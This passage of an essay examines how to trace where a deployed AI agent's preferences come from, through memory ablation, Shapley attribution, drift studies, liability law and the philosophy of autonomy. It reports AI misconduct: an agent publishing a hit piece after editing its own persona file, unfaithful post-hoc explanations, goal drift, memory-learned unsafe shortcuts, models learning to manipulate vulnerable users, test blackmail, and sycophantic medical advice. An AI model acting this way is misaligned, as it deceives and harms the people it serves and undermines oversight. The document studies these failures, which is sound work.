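The proposal depends on a standard for deciding which causes count as errors, and the programmers supply that standard too. If they got it wrong, the AI would check itself against a faulty standard. A typing mistake is easy to classify as an error, but it is much harder to say whether a goal is invalid because its author was in a hurry, had a commercial motive, or would have chosen differently after more thought. An AI that could always find some flaw in the history of an unwelcome goal might reason its way to rejecting every goal. Yudkowsky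 later declared the document obsolete.

Comparing the AI's goals with a published specification would help with the easy cases, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes in the specification itself.

### When the record is expensive, false or missing

Labels can become very large. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps and each step has two separate supports, its label contains 2^20 sets, or more than a million. De Kleer argues that real problems seldom force the system to consider every combination. He also warns against removing reasons directly, since every label may then need recalculating. He proposes attaching an extra assumption to any reason that someone might later withdraw, so that the system can withdraw the reason by marking the assumption as false. A developer who might want to withdraw rule D would have to attach such an assumption in advance.

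A more serious problem is that a stated reason may not be the real one. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

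Language models can do something similar. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. If an assistant writes its reasons into a log or memory file after deciding, the entries could be just as misleading. Doyle's system avoids this problem because it uses the recorded reasons to determine what to believe, so removing a reason, unlike deleting an explanation written afterwards, can change the system's beliefs.

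Most of a language model's preferences have no recorded reason. Its developer may have noted that a dataset was meant to teach the model to share calendars within a team. That note describes a cause of the preference, but the model doesn't use it, and withdrawing the dataset doesn't change the weights. Even retraining without the data may not remove the preference, as Rosser and Lee found when they filtered out the examples that supposedly taught a model its habits.

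A label can still serve as a hypothesis about such a model. If A, B, C and D are all statements in the assistant's prompt, a developer can test all 16 combinations without retraining. The label predicts that the assistant will share the calendar in seven of them. If the assistant also shares the calendar when the prompt contains none of the four statements, its weights must be supplying a reason that the label leaves out.

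## Agents that keep changing after release

In the calendar example, a developer could find every stated reason by reading the assistant's prompt. Many agents now also write notes that they reread in later sessions, and some can edit their own instructions. Their preferences can change without retraining, often while no one is monitoring them.

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act through its own accounts. A file called SOUL.md described the agent's character and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, along with an invitation to update the file as the agent learned who it was.

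In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh analyzes an agent whose operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file or changed. The free speech line has a spelling mistake that suggests a human author, while other lines read like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, but he can't tell how much of its combative character came from the operator and how much from its own edits. A dated copy of the file after each change, with a note of who made the change, would have shown this.

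### Where a preference can sit

A deployed agent's preference can depend on four layers.

| Layer | Contents | Readable record? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dispositions from training | No |
| Instructions | The developer's system prompt and the operator's files | Yes, for anyone with access |
| Stored memory | Notes, user profiles and saved procedures | Yes, though notes may omit their source |
| Current conversation | Messages and results from tools | Yes, until the software shortens or deletes it |

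Even the files that people can read can give a wrong picture of what shaped an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw's files, which include AGENTS.md for operating rules and MEMORY.md for lasting facts and preferences. By default, OpenClaw truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters, so a line in a long file may never reach the model. Another file contains instructions for the agent's first session, including one to delete the file afterward.

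A stored preference may also have no effect. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), even the best systems acted appropriately on no more than two thirds of the user preferences they had remembered. One agent recorded a peanut allergy and later recommended pad thai with crushed peanuts. To find out whether a stored preference affects an agent's behavior, an investigator has to remove it and see whether the behavior changes.

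### Removing one layer at a time, and together

Suppose a travel agent program usually books trains instead of flights. Its instructions mention the environment, and its memory contains notes about earlier trips. The investigator saves the state just before a booking, then repeats the choice many times with each combination of instructions and memory.

| Instructions | Memory | Probability of choosing the train |
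|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | 0.2 |
| Kept | Removed | 0.3 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.7 |
| Kept | Kept | 0.9 |

The instructions add 0.1 without the memory and 0.2 with it, so their Shapley share is 0.15. The memory adds 0.5 without the instructions and 0.6 with them, so its share is 0.55. The two shares add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

The remaining 0.2 comes from how the model responds to the request alone. It isn't the full contribution of the weights, which also determine how strongly the model responds to a note about trains. To study that effect, the investigator can run all four combinations again with a different model.

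With 100 runs per combination, each share has a standard error of about 0.04. The memory clearly matters, but the interaction of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.08 and could be due to chance. Removing the memory also shortens the prompt, so a version with unrelated notes of the same length is worth trying.

Comparing an agent with and without a suspect memory is less noisy when both versions start from exactly the same point. *DriftGuard* (2026) restores the same saved state of the agent, its tools and its surroundings for both versions, and uses the same random seed. It repeats each pair three times and takes a majority vote. It rewrites the memory to remove the suspected influence and keep the harmless content, rather than deleting the whole memory.

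Testing every combination of layers takes more runs than changing one layer at a time, but it can reveal interactions between them. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) varied the persona file, the model and the operating rules of OpenClaw agents separately. This shows how each change affects one standard agent, but not whether a persona file affects one model more than another. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five agent components, including tools, memory and planning. On a question-answering test, tools had by far the largest Shapley value, and planning lowered accuracy on average. The same design would work for studying a preference, although ten components would require 1,024 combinations.

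Memories often repeat one another, so overdetermination is a problem here too. *MeClear* (2026) proves that removing just one of two redundant memories has no measured effect.

### Finding the sentence responsible

An agent's memory may contain hundreds of sentences, too many to test in every combination. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of each sentence from a small number of random deletions.

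The investigator first makes many versions of the text, keeping or deleting each sentence at random with equal probability. For each version, the model calculates how probable its original answer would have been. The investigator then fits a linear model to the results:

log odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. Log odds suit a sum better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random versions were enough to identify the two sentences that mattered most, while deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98 versions.

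Random deletion handles repetition better than removing one note at a time. Suppose either of two notes raises the log odds of choosing the train by 2, and having both adds nothing. Each note matters only when the other is missing, which is in half of the versions, so each gets a weight of about 1. But the weights, like Shapley shares, would be the same if the notes worked only as a pair, so it is worth testing the highest-scoring notes in all combinations.

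If ContextCite gives no sentence in the context a high score, the preference probably comes from the model's weights. ContextCite can't find where a high-scoring sentence came from.

### How much running agents drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced a simulated stock market that much of the research on drift uses. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as maximising profit, and stakeholders then send messages pressing it to cut emissions instead. All the agents in that study drifted to some degree over contexts that could exceed 100,000 tokens.

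*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The researchers scored drift from 0, when all the money went toward the system prompt's goal, to 1, when it all went against that goal. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed close to 0. They then gave the other models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, drifted too. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

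The weights and the system prompt were the same in both tests, so the inherited history caused the difference. It's less clear that the models' goals changed. In a related experiment, the system prompt told the agent to switch from cutting emissions to making a profit. Several models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell their old environmental ones. Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as drift because the prompt required the agent to use the whole budget, but the new purchases suggest the models were at least trying to follow the new goal.

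In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 long sessions of real work, most of them spent writing software. At various points they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. One model said it had no favourite programming language after the filler, but chose Python after a real session.

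17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after a representative session than after filler, on a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely answers kept to the usual assistant manner. The change often appeared early and didn't grow steadily. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so it would be wrong to say that a particular session's events taught the model to like Python. The session may only have made the model more willing to name a favourite. Asking it to choose a language after the session and after filler, with no option to decline, would help to distinguish a change in preference from a change in willingness to state one.

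Some agents hardly drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that, in simulated conversations, values moved in 1.9% of characters with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. But the study used each character's first two conversations as the baseline, so a character that departed from its assigned values immediately would count as stable. Across the whole population, values did shift away from the intended ones.

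### Notes that change later choices

Mao, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when agents write their own memories (*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, 2026). In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right, then asks in a new session for a decluttering guide for clients. The agent can't see the first conversation, only the notes it chose to save. The researchers ran 1,600 such tasks on sixteen models and two agent frameworks, one of them OpenClaw.

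Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, though, and an agent that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it later. Comparing runs of the same task reduced the gap only slightly, from 32.5 to 28.4 points, but some models may still be easier for users to persuade than others.

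An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, gives more direct evidence about the cause. On the Hermes-Agent framework, a strong instruction against saving the claim reduced saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. Based on the model's other results, the drop in saving alone should have lowered reliance by only about 2 points, so the instruction must also have changed the content of the remaining notes or how the model treated the claim. Fewer of the remaining notes presented the claim as settled.

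Newer models did much better overall. On Hermes-Agent, reliance on the claim fell from 71% for GPT-5.5 to 15% for GPT-6 Sol. But for the newest models in four families, it was still 40.8% after saving and 16.8% otherwise.

The notes were poor evidence of where a preference came from. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a fact instead of an opinion. In 25%, it left out that the claim came from the user.

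Memory can also weaken safety when no user pushes a false claim. In one set of tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models with a memory of past successes and failures sometimes acted unsafely, while the same models without memory never did. From the memory, models could learn shortcuts that had accompanied past successes, such as doing whatever had earned high ratings.

### When an agent selects its own experience

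An agent that picks its own tasks also picks what it learns from. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models had stable preferences, such as for shorter tasks when the work was tedious.

Suppose two agents, A and B, start with different weights. For a month, each chooses its own jobs from the same list and keeps notes. An investigator then swaps their notes and measures how often each agent picks coding work. The figures are invented.

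| Agent | With A's notes | With B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 30% |

The agents differ by 60 points when each has its own notes. The Shapley rule attributes 35 of these points to the notes and 25 to the weights. But the notes differ because the agents chose different jobs, and apart from chance, they chose different jobs because their weights differed. Nearly all 60 points therefore trace back to the seed, 35 of them through experience. If the investigator had assigned the jobs at random, the notes would have been independent of the agents' tastes.

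Agents that choose training data could create a similar loop between generations of models. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents picked datasets to improve small language models. The average overlap between two runs, measured as the number of datasets they shared divided by the number that appeared in either, was 0.24 for runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. These agents were training other models, but an agent that trained its own successor might pass on its preferences for certain data.

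The loop can also include people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first conspiracy video −100, but it would change him, and he would rate each later one +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy over more than two steps is always to influence him.

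Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would also keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of Bob's preferences should count, earlier or later, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. An investigator could mistake Bob's later approval for independent evidence of what he wants, although the system helped to produce it.

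Training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

A model can also attract people who already agree with it. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. In their own experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback, which was 90% Democratic for one copy and 90% Republican for the other. The copies gave different answers to between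 12% and 41% of new political questions, depending on the model family.

In a smaller test, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when they learned from separate feedback and 3.8% when both learned from the whole population's. Each figure comes from a single run of a very small model, and real audiences are probably less divided than 90 to 10. Still, if a model's initial lean attracts the users who later train it, their feedback depends partly on the seed.

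### What to keep for later

Most of these tests are impossible unless someone saved the right records at the time.

| Record | What it makes possible | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Repeating a choice with the same weights | Providers retire old models |
| Dated instructions, with the author of each change | Finding when a line appeared and who added it | Developers may keep their prompts secret |
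| Memory entries with source, writer and date | Tracing a note back to a conversation | Personal information |
| The full prompt, including the memories it used | Testing layers and sentences | Privacy and storage |
| Random seed and sampling settings | Pairing runs closely | Some services don't offer them |
| Copies of the agent's files and tools | Restarting from the same point | Storage, and websites that have since changed |

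*MemLineage* (2026) describes a detailed memory entry that would record its writer, the time, any earlier entries it draws on, and hashes of the source and of the prompt at the time. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. If the source was an email that the user still has, an investigator can check that it matches the hash, but can't recover the email from the hash alone. This protects privacy but rules out a replay.

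A source can also be genuine but out of date. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which anyone can still trace after the customer has cancelled the booking. Notes therefore also need to record later corrections. Otherwise an investigator may correctly find where a preference came from but miss that the agent should have dropped it.

Few operators could keep every record, and users have good reasons to object if they try. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes an expiry date in its example of a memory record, so that old entries don't pile up. A reasonable compromise is to keep small records, such as versions and dated instructions, for every session, and to save full snapshots only for high-stakes actions and a random sample of sessions whose users have agreed. The random sample lets investigators see what the agent normally does, which they couldn't learn from the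 alarming cases alone.

### Asking the agent why

MJ Rathbun wrote of its SOUL.md, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." That was probably the most accurate answer it could give, because an agent that starts each session without memory of earlier ones knows about its past edits only from its files.

Models can report their own preferences with some accuracy. In experiments reviewed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), researchers trained models to make choices using random weights, such as how much a particular buyer cares about noise or price. The models then reported those weights in a separate conversation. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50, while reports from models without the training showed almost no correlation. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The models may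 have been recalling a fact about themselves learned in training rather than observing how they made a choice.

Even from a perfect report of this kind, an investigator would learn what a model prefers but not where the preference came from. Models also leave out obvious causes, as they did when the right answer was always option A. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result, in which models used hints planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

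An agent's explanation can still suggest what to test. If the travel program says it books trains because of a note from March, the investigator can remove the note and repeat the booking. She can also keep the note but change its date to June. If the program then says the preference dates from June, it is repeating what its file says, and its account is only as reliable as the file.

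## What an origin settles about responsibility

People often trace a preference because they want to hold someone responsible for it. A successful trace shows what caused the preference, but not who could have foreseen or prevented it, or who must answer for any harm.

### Three causes of one bad answer

Suppose one company releases a base model and another fine-tunes it into a health coach. A woman who has used the coach for months says she feels well and wants to stop taking her blood pressure tablets. The coach congratulates her. She stops taking them and has a stroke. An investigator repeats the conversation hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time. The results that follow are hypothetical.

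| What the investigator changes | How often the coach congratulates her |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| A different base model | 3% |
| Fine-tuning without the most encouraging examples | 4% |
| No note in memory that she dislikes lectures | 5% |

The base model, the fine-tuning and the note were all causes, since removing any one of them would probably have prevented the bad answer. But the table can't show who was at fault. If the base model's maker had published tests showing that the model gives in to users on medical questions, and the fine-tuner had ignored them, most people would blame the fine-tuner. They would blame the maker instead if it had found the problem and kept quiet. The woman's remark about lectures was also a cause, since it led to the note, but she had no way of knowing what effect it would have.

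Liability for the harm is a separate question from fault. An employer often has to pay for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was not careless. A law could likewise make the fine-tuner pay, even if it took every reasonable precaution, because it sold the coach and can insure against such losses.

Cause and responsibility are also separate in the investigations described earlier. If Anthropic is right that science fiction contributed to Claude's blackmail in tests, novelists helped to cause it, but hardly anyone would hold them responsible. Some testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update are evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen, whichever change made the model sycophantic.

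### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. We hold people responsible for a machine, he said, when they understand and control its behaviour well enough. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition by deciding how the machine will work. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. We can't blame the machine either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

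One reply is that responsibility doesn't require such detailed predictions. The fine-tuner couldn't have known that the coach would give this answer to this woman, but it could have known that a coach trained to encourage people would sometimes encourage bad decisions. Similarly, the common law has long made keepers of wild animals liable without proof of carelessness, even though someone who keeps a tiger can't predict whom it will bite.

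On a related view, whoever releases a system that keeps learning accepts responsibility for what it learns. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a similar arrangement for military robots, in which a person of high standing would agree in advance to answer for whatever the robot did. This ensures that someone will answer, but it doesn't make that person guilty. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people who suffer harm often want to punish someone who deserves it, and there may be no such person even if someone pays full compensation.

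Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible depends on the duties people assign to designers, sellers and users, which they can do before releasing the machine. She denied that the technology itself creates a responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument is most convincing about blame for a particular learned preference and least convincing about compensation. It also depends on how much a maker can find out. A company that tests every checkpoint and keeps old versions has more control than Matthias assumed, so it has less of an excuse when a preference changes for the worse.

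### European product liability

European law comes close to the view that releasing a learning system means accepting what it learns. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. People can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, which would include the woman's stroke but not a shift in her political opinions.

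Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the explanatory recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

One defence does depend on when a defect arose. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. But this defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer is able to update. A company that runs a model on its own servers therefore usually can't escape liability on the grounds that the model learned the defect after release.

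If someone else fine-tunes a downloadable model, its maker has a better chance of using the defence. But control includes consenting to another party's modification, and a court might treat a licence that permits fine-tuning as consent.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. This is easy if someone adds a motor to a bicycle and the original bell falls off. It is much harder with a neural network, because full fine-tuning can change every weight, and even a small adapter that leaves the original weights alone can change any answer. The fine-tuner's best evidence would be that the base model already gave the same bad advice. In the health coach example, that defence would probably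 fail, because the rate falls from 30% to 4% without the encouraging examples.

According to the recitals, continuous learning can be a substantial modification, and the product then counts as newly released on the date of the change. A court would need to know when the product changed, and dated checkpoints could show this.

If the base model is a defective component of the coach, the woman may be able to claim the whole amount from either company. The companies then split the cost between themselves under national law. An attribution method that divides the credit for a behaviour might help them negotiate, but the directive doesn't prescribe a formula, and the Shapley value doesn't reflect who was careless.

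### Who has to prove what

A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not how the defect arose. So the woman would not have to show whether the coach's eagerness came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Under the recitals, this includes new documents that the company has to compile from existing evidence. A timeline of changes to the training data would seem to qualify, but retraining the model would go well beyond compiling. The court presumes that the product is defective if the company refuses to disclose what it must, or if the product lacks logging that safety law requires.

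If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of difficulty, and add that a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that the difficulty exists. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

European courts had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group of products with an unusually high failure rate. The court held that a device from such a group could count as defective without proof that the device itself was faulty. A similar argument should apply to language models, because thousands of users may talk to copies of the same weights.

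Defendants therefore often find evidence about origins more useful than claimants do. They need it to show that a defect arose later, that their modification didn't affect the defect, or that another company should pay part of the damages.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, mainly covers what companies must do to make AI safe, rather than who compensates victims when it isn't. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must automatically log events throughout their life, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. If a system continues to learn, its provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

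These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

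The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes don't count if the provider described in advance how the system would change as it learned, so a provider that can predict how its system will drift can treat the drift as part of the original product. Officials were still preparing guidelines on substantial modification as of June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

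According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, business user or other third party takes over the original provider's duties when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. This rule has the same delayed dates.

A different test applies to general-purpose models, such as the base model behind the health coach. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), explains that a fine-tuner becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, the European Commission looks at computing power, and its *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. A fine-tuner that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new data. This guidance isn't legally binding.

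Compute is a poor measure of how much a preference has changed. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on a few hundred examples of bad career advice made it broadly misaligned, but used a tiny fraction of the compute of its original training. Someone who used such examples by accident would not become the provider of a new general-purpose model, although they could still be liable for a defective product.

Some of the Act's record-keeping duties already apply. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained a model, publish a summary of the training content, and tell businesses that build on the model where its data came from. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These records could help an investigator decide which sources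 to test, though a summary of billions of documents won't show which ones produced a preference.

### American cases

In the United States, much of the law on harm from AI comes from the states and from older rules on negligence and defective products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Google and the company behind a chatbot he had used. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including one against Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial could examine how much the underlying model had contributed.

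In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege, among other things, that OpenAI weakened its written rules on how its models should respond to talk of self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. Dated versions of those rules could show what the company intended and when that changed, but not how much each change affected the model's answers.

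Sometimes the effect of a system matters more than its origin. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims based on the software's unequal effects to continue. A plaintiff making such claims doesn't have to prove that anyone meant the software to discriminate, or identify the training data that made it do so.

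California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, addresses the responsibility gap by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault.

### Could an attribution method stand up in court?

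In most American civil cases, the claimant has to show that something is more likely than not. Some courts have applied this standard to drugs and chemicals by asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. The same calculation works for a training source. If p₁ is the rate of a harmful answer with the source and p₀ is the rate without it, then

probability that the source made the difference = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

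This assumes that the source never prevented a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have given. For the encouraging examples in the health coach's training, the result is (30 − 4) / 30, or 87%. If the rate without them had been 18%, the result would have been 40%, below the more-likely-than-not standard, even though the examples would clearly have made the coach worse. The figures for the base model and the note are 90% and 83%. All three sources can meet the standard at once because these percentages are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 100%.

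Both p₁ and p₀ have to come from an experiment. A retraining test with several random seeds and a control dataset could meet the civil standard for a whole dataset if it used the original base model and training procedure. Usually only the developer can run such a test. If an outside expert used a smaller model instead, the defence would reasonably object that this model wasn't the product that caused the harm.

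A list of influential training examples is much weaker evidence. American federal courts require expert evidence to rest on reliable methods, and judges often ask whether anyone has tested a method and how often it is wrong. Berdoz and colleagues present their attribution method as a step towards accountable AI, but their removal-and-retraining check covered only four texts generated by a small model. Opposing experts could also produce different lists, since Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between families of methods. No current method comes close to proving a single training example's influence on a large model beyond reasonable doubt.

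Simpler records may settle more disputes.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated checkpoints | Whether the behaviour appeared before or after another company took over | Which change caused it |
| Change log | Who changed the data, rewards or instructions, and when | Whether the change had any effect |
| Test results and internal messages | What a company knew before release | Where the behaviour came from |
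| Saved prompt and memory | What the model had in front of it when it answered | Why it responded as it did |

In the health coach case, a checkpoint from the day of the handover would be especially useful. If the base model already congratulated people for stopping their tablets, the fine-tuner could show that it had inherited the problem. If it didn't, the maker's position would be stronger, but the base model could still have had a hidden disposition that fine-tuning brought out. An internal message warning about the problem might matter more than either result, because it would show that someone could have prevented the harm.

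### Whose preference is it?

Courts decide who is accountable to other people. Philosophers have also asked when a preference is truly an agent's own, and whether that depends on how the agent acquired it.

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that what matters is the structure of a person's desires. Suppose two addicts crave a drug, but one wishes the craving didn't move him, while the other is glad that it does. Only the second addict identifies with his desire, so it is his own in a way that the first addict's is not. On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter how either of them came to have these attitudes.

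Alfred Mele challenged this in 1995 with a story about two philosophers. Ann has chosen over many years to put her work first. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has her secretly brainwashed overnight, and she wakes up with Ann's values. She reflects on her new devotion to work and fully endorses it. Ann and Beth now have the same structure of desires, yet only Ann's values seem to be her own. Mele argues that the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values, and left her with ones she can't shed.

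John Christman proposed a historical view in 1991, on which a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be thinking reasonably clearly, with nothing disabling her reflection. The old Beth would surely have resisted the brainwashing, but the new Beth may be grateful for it. Christman excludes reflection that the process itself has distorted, but it can be hard to tell distortion from a sincere change of mind.

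In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that responsibility depends on both a person's history and her present abilities. In their view, a person is responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. She makes it her own over time, by coming to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and who can fairly be praised or blamed. A way of deciding that someone implanted in her last night would lack this history, so it would not yet be her own.

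Defenders of Frankfurt reply that nobody chooses their first values. Parents, genes and luck shape a child before she can assess anything, and when she later chooses values, she draws on the ones she already has. Galen Strawson used a similar regress in 1994 to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Frankfurt himself accepted that manipulation could produce values that were a person's own, since in his view we all owe our characters to causes we didn't control.

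The historical views can answer part of this, because they don't require anyone to choose their first values. A small child has no developed ability to assess values, so her upbringing doesn't bypass it the way brainwashing bypassed Beth's. But the starting point is harder to ignore in another of Mele's cases, from 2006. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that it will grow into a man named Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie has an ordinary childhood and nobody tampers with his mind. If he isn't responsible for the act, it is hard to see why an ordinary person would be responsible for theirs in a world where earlier causes determine everything. If he is, then values can be an agent's own even though someone designed the starting state to produce them.

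In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic leans towards the structural view. It writes that "everyone's character comes from somewhere", and hopes that Claude's attitudes can be a coherent expression of who Claude is, one that Claude endorses. Anthropic also accepts that training shapes this endorsement, so the endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic chose the right values. On Mele's view, pretraining would resemble a child's upbringing, since there are no earlier values to override. Fine-tuning that directly changes the weights of a model with settled values looks more like what happened to Beth, while giving the model reasons in a conversation looks more like persuasion. All of this assumes that a language model can have values of its own in the relevant sense, which these theories of human responsibility don't establish.

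Measuring how much of a preference came from fine-tuning doesn't settle the dispute between Frankfurt and his critics. On Frankfurt's view, a preference's origin has no bearing on whether it is the agent's own. His critics think it matters whether the process that produced the preference engaged the agent's judgement or bypassed it, and knowing that half of the preference came from fine-tuning doesn't show which happened.

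### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called the resulting preferences adaptive. They form without the person noticing, as a way of reducing frustration. He distinguished them from deliberate efforts to want less, and from preferences acquired by trying the alternatives.

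Adaptive preferences make it risky to judge a situation by how content people are with it. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that severely deprived people may report being satisfied because they have learned to expect little. But adapting isn't always a mistake. A runner who can no longer run after an injury may come to love painting, and it would be strange to dismiss that love because the injury led to it.

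Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available. Suppose a village school doesn't admit girls, and a young woman says she has no wish to study. If the school starts admitting girls and she soon wants to enrol, her earlier preference was probably adaptive. If she attends for a year and still prefers to leave, that is better evidence that she doesn't like studying, though a habit of low expectations could also persist after the rule ends.

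The experiment can mislead in the other direction too. Serene Khader argues that people who seem to accept unfair restrictions are often making the best bargain they can. A second young woman in the village may have wanted to study all along but said otherwise to avoid a quarrel with her family. Both women enrol when the school opens to girls, so the enrolment records don't show that only the first has changed what she wants.
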